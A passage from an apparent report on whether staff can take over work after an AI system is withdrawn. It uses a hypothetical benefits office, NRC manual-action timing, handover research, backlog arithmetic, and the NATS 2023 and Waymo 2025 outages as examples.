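In an invented example, operators have to start a cooling pump by hand within 30 minutes of an alarm. The analysts allow 2 minutes to acknowledge the alarm, 5 to diagnose the fault and choose a procedure, 6 to walk to a local panel, 3 to start the pump and 2 to confirm that water is flowing, so T₂ is 18 minutes. The worst credible single error is going to the wrong panel, which would add 6 minutes, so M is 6. T₂ and M add up to 24 minutes, which is less than the 30 minutes of T₃, so the plan passes by these estimates.

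NRC reviewers would still look closely at this plan, because it leaves only 12 minutes between the time required and the time available, and they give extra attention to any action with less than about 30. That threshold only triggers a closer look, unlike the 30-minute target proposed for chemical plants. For such tight actions, the owner should also check the estimate by at least two methods, such as a walkthrough and a trial on a partial simulator. People who didn't make the estimate should do the checking, because they are more likely to catch an assumption that nobody wrote down.

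The same calculation works for the benefits office. To pass, its officers had to make a first decision by the start of day 2, which allowed them 8 working hours. They took exactly 8, so they had no margin. If the worst credible error is an out-of-date contact list that adds two hours, the office would need 10 hours. Keeping the officers' permissions active all year would remove the three-hour access stage and bring the total to 5 + 2 = 7 hours, which is within the limit.

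One weakness in this comparison is that the office chose its own 8-hour limit, while physics fixes the time available in a reactor. To use the method honestly, the office should work out when a delay starts to hurt claimants and base the deadline on that, before it knows how fast its staff are.

### Why the slowest crew matters

After the analysts make their estimates, the owner runs the event in real time on a simulator that matches the plant, using operators who would do the job and crews no larger than those in the analysis. The NRC applies two tests to the crews' times. The average must be no longer than the estimated time required, which checks that the estimate was sensible. Each crew's time plus the margin must also be less than the time available.

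Suppose four crews try to start the cooling pump.

| Crew | Minutes taken | With 6-minute margin | Under 30 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 20 | Yes |
| B | 16 | 22 | Yes |
| C | 17 | 23 | Yes |
| D | 25 | 31 | No |

The average time is 18 minutes, as the analysts predicted. Crew D started the pump with 5 minutes to spare, but the plan still fails because a single wrong turn would add 6 minutes and make that crew late.

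This strictness is needed because nobody can choose which crew is on duty when the controls fail, and crew A's speed doesn't help if crew D is on duty. The driving research suggests that averages are especially misleading for takeovers, because a minority of people take much longer than the rest. Martens and Zhang described collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Zhang and colleagues found that average takeover times and their spread rose together, with a correlation of 0.82, so a takeover that is slow on average is likely to be unpredictable as well.

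Unlike operators in a control room, officers in an office share a queue, so a fast one can make up for a slow one, and their combined total is a reasonable measure of daily output. The early stages still depend on individuals. If only two managers can order a takeover, or only one technician can restore permissions, the whole office waits for whichever of them is on duty. The office should time those stages with each person who might have to carry them out, and hold at least one drill with the reduced staffing of a holiday week. A good national average does not help claimants in the slowest district, so an organisation with several offices or shifts should report each one's time.

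The 2007 fire guide is less strict about how many crews are tested. It lets one established crew carry out the demonstration and relies on the margin to cover differences between crews. But the owner must pick that crew at random, and not only from those that trained most recently. The NRC calls such favourable arrangements "preconditioning", and also forbids gathering the tools in one place beforehand or loosening valves that tend to stick just for the demonstration. An office that tests only one team should take the same precautions, and should not fix broken permissions just for the test.

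When a crew fails, the owner has to change the plan and test it again. For example, it might move the pump control into the control room to save the six-minute walk. If no manual plan works, the NRC advises the owner to consider automating the action. A reactor can have a second automatic system that does not share the first one's defect. An organisation that wants to know whether its people can manage without AI does not have that option. It has to find more staff, simplify the work or accept that it cannot reclaim the function in the time it has.

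### Keeping the result valid

A good test result can become outdated without anyone noticing, because operators forget steps they never use and engineers who alter a panel may not know that somebody depends on it in an emergency. The NRC therefore requires a plan for long-term monitoring of whether operators can still perform the actions that the safety analysis relies on. Owners must protect the relevant procedure steps from accidental changes and teach designers why those steps matter, but the NRC does not expect them to repeat the full simulator test periodically. Problems that operators report must reach the people who can fix them, and the owner keeps the monitoring results on site for inspectors.

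For fires, the NRC matches the amount of practice to the difficulty of the action. Regular training is enough for simple actions, but complex ones need repeat demonstrations from time to time, particularly where several people must act in a set order or interpret many alarms at once. The guide recommends rotating these demonstrations until every crew has done them. If a crew fails a later demonstration, the whole arrangement is in question, and the owner must correct the problem or protect the plant some other way.

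The benefits office could follow this pattern with fairly little effort. Once a month, each named officer could log in and take a test claim through to approval, which would reveal a lost permission within weeks. Officers could also decide a few real claims by hand every month, with the AI's answer hidden until they finish. The office should repeat the timed drill after changes such as a major revision of the benefit rules, a new claims database or the departure of several experienced officers, because a time to resume of 24 hours describes the staff, software and rules in place when the office measured it.

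## Records and understanding lost at the handover

The benefits officers spent an hour and a half of their first day working out which claims were open and how far each had got. Their success depended on what the AI had left in a form people could use. An ordinary recovery point objective (RPO) limits only the age of the last usable backup, but for a withdrawal drill it should limit the age of the last state that people can read and understand.

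Even a fully up-to-date record may leave out a promise to a claimant or the reason for a refusal, so the office needs a separate measure for each kind of loss.

| What people lose | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Records that exist only inside the AI system | Decisions made since the last export | Age of the last readable record |
| The state of half-finished work | A promise to wait until Friday for a payslip | Share of open cases a person can continue without starting again |
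| The reasons behind earlier decisions | Why the AI refused a claim in March | Share of sampled decisions a person can explain correctly from the file |

### Records that exist only inside the AI

Suppose the agents keep their decisions in their own data store, which the office backs up every 15 minutes. From time to time they also export a readable record of each claim to the office's case database. The organisers switch off the AI at 9 am, and the last export ran at 1 pm the day before. The office closes at 5 pm, so the last readable record is four working hours old. The agents decide 1,000 claims in an eight-hour day, or 125 an hour:

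125 claims an hour × 4 hours = 500 claims

Officers still have the claim forms, but they cannot read the decisions, so they must decide all 500 claims again. At 900 decisions a day, that is more than half a day's work. By the ordinary computing measure, the loss would be at most 15 minutes, or about 31 claims, because the backup is intact. Exporting every half hour would leave at most 63 claims to redo, which makes this the easiest of the losses to prevent.

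Officers may be able to open a record but not understand it, for instance if it gives a claim's status as a code that only the agents used. To test this, the organisers can pick claims at random from the latest export and ask officers to state the outcome and the amount of each award. If the officers can't, the organisers work back through earlier exports until they reach one that officers understand, and report its age as the result. Even a clear record can go out of date in storage, as flight data does.

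Some of the 500 claimants will already have received money or a letter, so an officer who starts afresh could pay someone twice or refuse someone who holds an approval. Officers should first check the bank's payment records and the log of outgoing letters, since both exist outside the AI. In a drill the agents' store survives, so the organisers can compare the new payments and letters with the originals before sending them.

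### Half-finished work

An AI agent may have given a claimant until Friday to send a payslip, or paid her an emergency advance. If the officer who takes over doesn't know this, they may refuse her claim on Wednesday or pay the advance again. The same problem arises when one AI model takes over from another. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) points out that a recent transcript can omit earlier decisions and completed work, so the successor may not know that a user has confirmed a choice or that an operation no longer needs doing.

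To measure this loss, the organisers draw a random sample of the claims that were open when the AI was switched off. For each claim, an officer who sees only the file writes down what has happened, what the office has promised and what should happen next. The claim counts as continuable if these answers match the AI's own store, which the organisers open afterwards, and the officer would not have to repeat a finished step. If officers can continue 30 of 50 claims, the share is 60%, but with a sample that small, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

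KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much missing context hinders programming work. They interrupted an AI agent at set points in 75 tasks and had other AI agents continue the work, with 2,172 such continuations in the main experiment. Some successors received only the files. Others also received the full log of the first agent's actions, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed headings. The median number of steps was 20–59% lower for successors with a record than for those with only the files, depending on the model and the kind of record. Successors with a record also solved somewhat more tasks, though for two of the three models the gains from summaries and notes were not statistically significant.

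Successors given only the files took the most steps when the first agent had already failed a test and started a repair, because the files did not show what had gone wrong. An office might see the same problem with a claim if the agent's first attempt to confirm someone's income had failed. The percentages describe AI successors and probably do not apply to people, but an office can use the same design by giving different officers the same unfinished claims with different amounts of context.

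The best evidence on handovers between people comes from hospitals. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied junior doctors at nine hospitals before and after a programme called I-PASS. Outgoing doctors learned to describe how ill each patient was, summarise the case, list the actions needed and say what might go wrong, and incoming doctors learned to repeat the main points back. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Spoken handovers took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes a patient.

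The study had no separate control group, so another change over the same period could have caused the improvement. Harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed about level, as one would expect if better handovers were the cause, but errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handovers in a later programme. Eight of nine content elements were still better after 18 months, yet readmission rates did not change significantly. A complete handover note is therefore weak evidence that the next person will do better, so the office should test whether officers can continue a claim rather than whether every heading is filled in.

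In a hospital handover, the outgoing doctor can also correct mistakes in what the incoming doctor repeats back. Benefits officers couldn't get such corrections from the AI once it was off. If the office has notice of a withdrawal, officers can summarise open claims and check the summaries against the agents' records while the system is still running, but after a sudden loss they have only the file.

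### The reasons behind earlier decisions

Officers need the reasons for past decisions when a claimant appeals, when a temporary award comes up for review, or when they want to treat a similar claim the same way. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes two related problems in software teams. *Cognitive debt* is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and *intent debt* is the loss of the reasons behind the system's design. An office could have either problem alone. Its files might state the reason for every decision while nobody knows the rules well enough to understand those reasons, or its officers might be experts while its files contain no reasons.

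Asking officers to explain a random sample of past decisions from the files, and having someone who knows the benefit rules judge the explanations, would reveal both problems. The standard has to be fairly strict, because an officer can copy "savings above the limit" from a file without understanding it. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, a conceptual paper with no trial behind it, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) warn that a correct answer, a confident manner, or finding an explanation clear is not enough to demonstrate understanding. The assessor can therefore also ask about a changed case, such as whether the office would still have refused the claim if the claimant's partner had moved out.

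### What people remember after the AI did the work

Staff who supervised the AI may not remember what the files leave out. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes an experiment that automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then made it fail. People with a poorer grasp of the current situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept made a large difference, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that, in a simulated air traffic control task, participants with less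 automation were faster to resolve conflicts the automation had missed.

Software development is a closer parallel to benefit claims because code, like a claim file, is a record that someone else may have to understand later. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, which ran the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior and took a quiz without AI straight afterwards. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who had coded by hand, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

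Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged under 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged at least 65%. This evidence is only suggestive, because each pattern of use covered just two to seven people, who chose it themselves. The quiz also came too soon to show what anyone would remember months later.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 computer science students on the code they had just produced for a small game website. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets. The agent group built better websites but did much worse on the test. Within that group, students who checked the agent's edits file by file scored higher than those who accepted edits automatically, but still below the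 chatbot group's average.

Both groups then extended their websites without the agent and did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues' analysis suggests that the agent users started with better code, which made up for understanding it less. Benefits officers might similarly be able to continue a well-organised claim without being able to explain it, so the office should not use either ability as a measure of the other.

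Officers who take over from autonomous agents are in a weaker position than any of these participants, because they had no part in producing the decisions. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment that also tested participants on code that was entirely new to them. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot. For a third piece, they read only a description of the task. The researchers then planted errors in all three pieces and asked participants to find them.

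| Code being checked | Planted errors found | Estimated seconds per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 |
| Written with AI | 80% | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 |

Participants lost some understanding by working with the AI, but they understood far less when they had no part in the work. In unfamiliar code, 12.7% of the errors they reported were false alarms, compared with 3.4% in code they had written with AI. The tasks were short, and the unfamiliar code contained five errors rather than four, so the exact figures mean little for an office. The ranking still supports the monthly practice of deciding a few claims by hand.

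*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment, found no significant harm when new developers took over AI-assisted code. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. Developers added a feature to a web application with or without AI help, and new developers then changed the results without AI. The new developers were not significantly slower on code written with AI, and the quality of their work did not differ significantly. This is compatible with the other studies, which found a loss of understanding in the people who had used AI, while this one tested whether the code was harder for someone else to work on. The data are from late 2024, before coding agents became common, when a developer still steered the work, so the result may not hold for a claim that no person handled.

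Loss of understanding can also stay hidden, as the missing step did at AccComp. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which collects the views of software practitioners, notes that cognitive debt can go unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests. It recommends that reviewers question the reasoning behind a change as well as how the code behaves.

### Timing the reconstruction of one decision

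The share of decisions that officers can explain does not show how long an explanation takes. A proposal called the "proof drill" would measure that. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on technology governance, suggests that organisations regularly pick one recent case in which AI influenced the outcome. A team then has a limited time to assemble a short file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. The file must contain:

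- a timestamped trail of the input, the AI's output, any human edits and the action taken
- a record of the system in force at the time, including the model version, its instructions and its main settings
- the information that materially shaped the outcome, and where it came from
- the person responsible, the checks made, and the reasons for any later changes to the system

Bouzoukas describes a hypothetical firm that uses AI to prioritise customer complaints, including those about safety. A reviewer asks why one complaint received low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no record linking the complaint to the AI's output, any human review and the final routing. Bouzoukas would treat this failure as a reason to fix the records and repeat the test, not as proof of wrongdoing. The article suggests a limit of 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds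 of work, but the limit depends on the risk.

Bouzoukas designed the proof drill for regulators examining a working system and reports no trial of it, so organisers would need to adapt it for a withdrawal. The AI should stay off throughout, and the officers who would take over should do the reconstruction without help from the engineers who built the system. The organisers should choose the case at random, because a manager would be tempted to pick a tidy one. They should repeat the exercise with several cases, since one success is weak evidence about the rest.

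The time limit should depend on what the office needs the file for. Three days may be quick enough for an appeal, but it is too slow for an open claim, because the officer still has to make the decision and the office has promised that nobody will wait more than five working days.

### Whether good logs solve the problem

A complete log of what the agents do would help an office with records trapped inside the AI, though it may not prevent all these losses. Leach recommends "reproducible decision logs" as part of recovering an AI system. In KC and Budathoki's work, successors generally did best when they had the full log.

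Those successors, however, were AI models that could read far more than a person has time for. The typical starting prompt was about 87,000 characters with a full log and about 10,000 with structured notes. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, a person would need about an hour to read the longer prompt and seven minutes to read the shorter one. A benefit claim might produce a shorter log than a programming task, but the benefits officers had only an hour and a half to understand all their open claims. They could save time by searching the log, but an officer is unlikely to search for a promise they have never heard of. Reproducibility doesn't help while the AI is off, because nobody can run the decision again.

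A short account of each claim, written by the AI, could help, but it may be wrong. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what produced the decision. The account might cite the savings limit when the agent had misread a date. An officer who repeated that reason would sound convincing, so the assessor should check it against the evidence in the file. People also may not absorb an accurate account. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the agent summarised its edits and showed users each change, but those users still understood their code less well.

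KC and Budathoki designed their structured notes to deal with part of this problem. Software filled in some headings directly from the logs, such as which files had changed and which test had run last, and the agent wrote the rest. The successors' instructions described the notes as historical evidence to check, not as the truth. A benefits office could likewise take payments, letters and promised dates from the systems that recorded them, and put the agent's reasons under a separate heading labelled as the agent's own account. During a drill, the office could give some officers these notes and others the full logs for the same claims, and compare how many claims each group could continue and explain in the time they had.

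## Backlog and the capacity of the people who take over

Officers who can pick up a claim and explain it may still be too few to keep pace with the work. At the benefits office they settle at 900 decisions a day while 1,000 claims arrive, so every day ends with more unfinished claims than it began with. A *backlog* is work that has arrived and is not yet finished. In a withdrawal drill it comes from a short sum:

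backlog = work that has arrived + work that people must redo − work they have finished

### The benefits office after ten days

Over the ten working days of the drill, 10,000 claims arrive. Officers also have to redo the 500 claims whose decisions they could not read, and they decide 7,200 claims in total:

10,000 + 500 − 7,200 = 3,300 claims

Without the 500 to redo, the backlog would be 2,800. Neither figure includes claims that were waiting for a claimant's reply when the AI stopped. A real office would have to add those claims as the replies came in.

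| End of working day | Arrived so far | To redo | Decided so far | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 500 | 300 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 500 | 900 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 500 | 7,200 | 3,300 |
| 22, if the AI stays off | 22,000 | 500 | 18,000 | 4,500 |

If officers take claims in the order they arrived, the waiting time is roughly the backlog divided by daily output. With a backlog of 3,300 claims on day 10 and 900 decisions a day, they will reach the newest claim in about 3.7 working days. The office passes its test, which required that no claim wait more than five working days.

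The office has passed the test, but its staff cannot sustain the function. Officers can decide 4,500 claims in five days, so new claims will wait too long once the backlog exceeds that number. On day 10 the backlog is 3,300 and growing by 100 a day, so it will reach the 4,500 limit on day 22.

A manager who looked only at completed claims would discover the problem late. The first claims to miss the limit arrive on day 23, and officers don't finish them until day 28. The ten-day drill would have ended 18 days earlier, and people would remember it as a success.

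Most of the backlog on day 10 comes from the slow start. The first three days add 2,100 claims, the redone decisions add 500, and the seven days at full pace add only 700. If officers had decided 900 claims a day from the first morning, the backlog on day 10 would have been 1,500 and the office would have kept its promise until day 40. It will still break its promise eventually if 1,000 claims arrive each day and officers decide only 900.

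When the AI returns, it reduces the backlog only if it can decide more claims each day than arrive. If it can handle 1,500 claims a day and 1,000 new ones arrive, it removes 500 a day from the backlog and clears all 3,300 in 6.6 working days. If it could handle only 1,000 a day, the backlog would never shrink unless officers kept helping.

### Five measures to report

The same few numbers supply five measures, and an organisation should report them together because each can look healthy while another is getting worse.

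| Measure | Calculation | Benefits office, day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of arrivals | Daily output ÷ daily arrivals | 90% |
| Growth of the backlog | Daily arrivals − daily output | 100 claims a day |
| Age of the oldest open case | Time since it arrived | 3.3 working days |
| Days until the limit | (Waiting limit × daily output − backlog) ÷ growth | 12 working days |
| Time to clear | Backlog ÷ (daily capacity once the AI returns − daily arrivals) | 6.6 working days |

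The office should use the steady rate of 900 for daily output. The average over the whole drill is 720 because it includes the slower first three days. An office that used the average would expect to reach the limit about a day after the drill ended.

The oldest case is 3.3 days old only if officers work in order. People under pressure tend to take easy cases first, which raises the daily count but leaves a few claimants waiting a very long time. If an officer put aside a complicated claim that arrived on the first morning, it would be ten days old by the end of the drill. Dividing the backlog by output would still give 3.7 days, so the office has to look up the actual age of its oldest case.

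Picking easy claims also makes the remaining backlog slower to work through. If the 3,300 claims left on day 10 each took a third longer than usual, officers would get through 675 a day and need 4.9 days rather than 3.7. The office can check for this by comparing finished and unfinished claims, for instance by the share that involve self-employed people or missing documents.

### The failure of UK flight-plan processing

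On 28 August 2023, a software failure forced British air traffic control to work manually, at less than a tenth of the usual pace. The software was conventional, not AI, but few takeovers have such a detailed public record. NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic over Britain, published an hour-by-hour investigation. Its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel, which reported in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

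Airlines file a plan for each flight, and a NATS system translates the plans into a form that controllers' equipment can use. At 8:32 am on a bank holiday Monday, it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two places with the same three-letter code, Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software matched the code to the wrong place and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It shut itself down rather than pass bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software and received the same plan, so both had shut down within about 20 seconds.

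At peak times the automatic system had processed more than 800 flight plans an hour, but people could enter only about 60 by hand. They used seven terminals at the Swanwick control centre that NATS normally used to correct the few plans the software rejected. If plans had kept arriving at 800 an hour, the manual backlog would have grown by 740 an hour, reaching nearly 3,000 after four hours. People could not enter plans fast enough for the normal number of flights, so NATS had to reduce it.

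NATS did not have to restrict flights immediately, because a separate system always held the next four hours of flight plans. In practice, this gave it less than four hours. Flights change their routes, heights and departure times, and with the automatic system off, only the staff at the terminals were updating the stored plans, so the data became less accurate from the first minute. A larger store would mostly have held more outdated plans. When the CAA's panel asked whether one would have helped, NATS replied that it would still have needed to restrict flights after about two hours, because by then there were too many changes for people to enter.

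NATS tightened its limits in steps as the stored data ran down.

| In force from | Flights an hour, Swanwick airspace | Flights an hour, Prestwick airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 am | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| 12:30 pm | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 1:00 pm | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The first step allowed about three-quarters of the expected traffic. The second allowed roughly the rate of manual entry, and the third allowed half that rate. By then, controllers in neighbouring countries were sending more and more notices of aircraft due to arrive within 30 to 40 minutes, for which NATS had no up-to-date plan. Staff had to enter those first. Airlines also tend to file more changes during a disruption as they look for ways around it, so the manual workload rose when staff were least able to handle it.

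A benefits office should expect something similar. Claimants who hear nothing for a week will call, and some will apply again in case the first form was lost. Answering calls leaves staff less time to decide claims, and each duplicate form adds another claim, so the backlog can grow faster than 100 a day.

### Acting before the buffer runs out

NATS staff disagreed about how long the four-hour store would protect them. Most understood that it would be less than four hours, but some expected restrictions only near the end of that period, if engineers still had no solution. The people running air traffic operations planned to act much earlier. NATS found that these views converged as the morning went on, and classed the disagreement as a minor finding, meaning it caused additional problems but not the incident itself.

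Such a misunderstanding could cost time, because an engineer who believes that nothing will happen until 12:30 has less reason to call for help at 9:30. The engineers did not contact the software's supplier until 12:39, after the store was empty, and the supplier estimates that it found a solution within 30 minutes. NATS concluded that an earlier call would most likely have shortened the failure, but it does not attribute the delay to the disagreement about the store.

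The useful deadline is the last moment when action can still work, which comes well before the buffer is empty. Many flights bound for Britain take off hours before they arrive, so NATS had to publish its restrictions long before 12:32, when the stored data would run out. At the benefits office, the buffer is the 12 days between the end of the drill and the day the backlog reaches its limit. If a new officer needs ten working days of training, the office has to start training people by day 12. A manager who is told that the limit is 12 days away and plans to review the matter in a week will miss that date.

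### Disruption after the repair

The automatic system resumed at 2:27 pm, nearly six hours after it failed. The number of aircraft over Britain was lowest between 3 and 4 pm because the restrictions were still in force. NATS lifted the last of them at 6:03 pm.

By that evening controllers had spare capacity. At 8:30 pm they expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick, compared with about 20 normally. Airlines had cancelled flights during the day without knowing when the system would be repaired, and many of their aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. The panel reported that some passengers did not finish their rerouted journeys until the following weekend. Bristol Airport recorded its last effects a week after the failure.

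The CAA estimates that the incident affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. Airlines and airports complained to the panel that NATS had treated the incident as over once it lifted the restrictions. It had ended its conference calls with them earlier, at 3 pm. The backlog had gone from NATS's point of view, but much of it had moved to the airlines.

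An organisation that measures time to clear should therefore keep measuring until the people who receive the results have acted on them. The benefits office might send its last overdue decision on day 17, but the housing department could need another week to act on so many decisions at once.

### Counting refused work

NATS had no large queue of flights that day because it had turned so many away. The restrictions delayed 575 flights by an average of about 1 hour 50 minutes. But NATS had forecast 7,536 flights in British airspace, and only 5,592 used it. The other 1,944 were cancelled or went around Britain, and they do not appear in the delay figures. Airlines cancel some flights for other reasons and a forecast is never exact, so the failure may not account for every one. Still, judging the incident by delays alone would miss most of the disruption.

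Refusing flights was the right decision, since controllers without accurate data might have lost track of aircraft, and NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure. But the measurement should include the refusals.

The benefits office could improve its figures the same way. Suppose it limits its online form to 800 claims a day during the drill and asks everyone else to try again later. Officers still decide 7,200 claims, but the result looks far better:

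8,000 + 500 − 7,200 = 1,300 claims

The newest claim now waits only 1.4 days, output is 113% of arrivals, and the backlog is falling by 100 a day instead of growing. From these figures, an observer would conclude that people could run the function indefinitely, even though 2,000 claimants had been unable to apply. If they all apply when the AI returns, the AI will still have the original 3,300 claims to clear, which will take the same 6.6 days.

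To prevent this, the office should count everyone who tries to claim, whether or not it accepts the form, and divide its output by that total. The result is 90% in both versions of the drill. Some refusals are harder to spot than a closed form. An office can return claims for small omissions that it used to correct itself, or leave its telephone unanswered until people give up. Comparing returned forms and abandoned calls with those in a normal fortnight would reveal most of these refusals.

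### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis kept working but needed more human help than was available. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests led to a backlog and slow replies. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply and added to the congestion.

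The lights began failing around noon, and the staff kept up with requests for several hours. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that requests began to far exceed the usual volume at about 5 pm and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of slow replies.

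Average staffing is of little use for judging such an evening. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, as of February 2026. That may be plenty when cars in different cities request help at different times. A power cut makes many cars request help at once. If 100 do so in the same minute, at least 30 have to wait, even if every assistant is free when the requests arrive. Outsiders cannot calculate how close the service normally runs to its limit without knowing how often the cars request help. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies that answered Senator Ed Markey's questions disclosed this.

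Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account partly supports this. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and was now revising them "to match our current scale". A team that can handle every request from a small fleet may be far too small once the fleet has grown. An organisation should therefore repeat its capacity calculation whenever the AI's workload grows.

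Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that the cars ask less often. These changes should reduce the backlog in the next power cut by relying less on people, so they would not help an organisation find out whether its staff could manage without the AI.

Suspending the service also turned away passengers, who should be included in the count of refused work. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes another suspension 11 months later, when several cars got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic.

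### Work that falls on other people

The city had to deal with part of Waymo's backlog. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls took 2 hours 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. At the substation where the power cut began, firefighters had to move a Waymo car before other crews could get in.

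Dispatchers were already receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to driverless cars. The city acknowledges that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also expects that its figures are too low, because staff were too busy to write reports. Even so, its records include at least four cases in which emergency workers moved Waymo's cars, while the company knew of only two. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides, so stopping new rides did not immediately clear the backlog.

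The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that someone had to retrieve a Waymo car by hand at least 63 times. At a hearing in March 2026, city officials and the company agreed that emergency workers were having to do this too often.

The benefits office may likewise pass work to other people without noticing. If officers stop answering the telephone, claimants will go to advice charities or their local councillors. The office could ask a few of them to count the claimants who contact them during the drill.

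The office should also count the work left undone by the staff it borrows. Suppose some of the officers deciding claims come from the appeals team, which normally settles all 40 appeals that arrive each day and now settles none. After ten days, 400 appeals are waiting. If the team can settle 50 a day when it returns, the backlog shrinks by ten a day and takes 40 working days to clear. The claims backlog would be gone in 6.6 days, but the drill would delay appeals against refusals for two months. The office should report the two backlogs separately, because an appeal and a new claim take different amounts of work.

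### How long people can keep going

In a short drill, staff can work at a pace they could not keep up for a month. During the NATS incident, people came in early, stayed after their shifts and answered calls while off duty on a public holiday. NATS praised this and noted how much the response had depended on goodwill. The restrictions were over by the evening, so the incident is weak evidence of what the same people could have done in a second week.

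Overtime can hide a large shortfall in capacity. Suppose the officers had reached 900 decisions a day only by working nine hours instead of eight. In normal hours they would decide 800 claims a day, and the backlog would grow by 200 a day rather than 100. If they stopped overtime after day 10, the waiting limit would correspond to a backlog of 4,000 claims, and the office would reach it midway through day 14 instead of on day 22.

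Even slight fatigue has a large effect, because the backlog grows by the small difference between two large numbers, the claims received and the claims decided each day. If tired officers worked 5% more slowly after day 10, they would decide 855 claims a day. The backlog would then grow by 145 a day, 45% faster than before, and the time left before the limit would fall from 12 days to less than 7. Hurried or tired officers may also make more mistakes, and every decision that someone has to correct goes back into the backlog.

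A ten-day drill can detect some of this if the office records hours as well as decisions. A drop in output per hour between the end of the first week and the second is an early sign of fatigue, although it may be hidden if officers are still relearning the job and getting faster. Sick days, cancelled leave and postponed training also matter, since staff can put off leave and training for a fortnight but not for a year. Officers in a drill also know when it will end, which probably makes long hours easier to bear. After a real withdrawal they might not, so the office should base its forecast on output in normal hours.

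A permanent reserve of staff would reduce the strain, but it can be expensive. NATS told the CAA's panel that it would need about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year, to process 80% of the automatic system's volume by hand during the busiest seven months. It also expected manual entry on that scale to cause an unacceptable number of errors. The panel agreed that the expense was not justified but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements. The panel estimated that the failure cost between £75 million and £100 million, so a reserve that prevented all of that loss would pay for itself if such a failure happened every seven to nine years. A reserve that could process only 80% of the volume would not prevent all of it, and most of the savings would go to airlines and passengers, while NATS would bear the initial cost.

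People in reserve also need regular practice. When the panel asked about having more specialist engineers on site at all times, NATS doubted that these engineers could maintain their expertise, because its existing specialists gain theirs through their daily project work. The benefits office has an easier problem because it is only 100 decisions a day short. It could train staff from other teams and include them in the officers' monthly practice on real claims, as long as it also planned for the work they would leave behind.

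## Error rates and loss of quality

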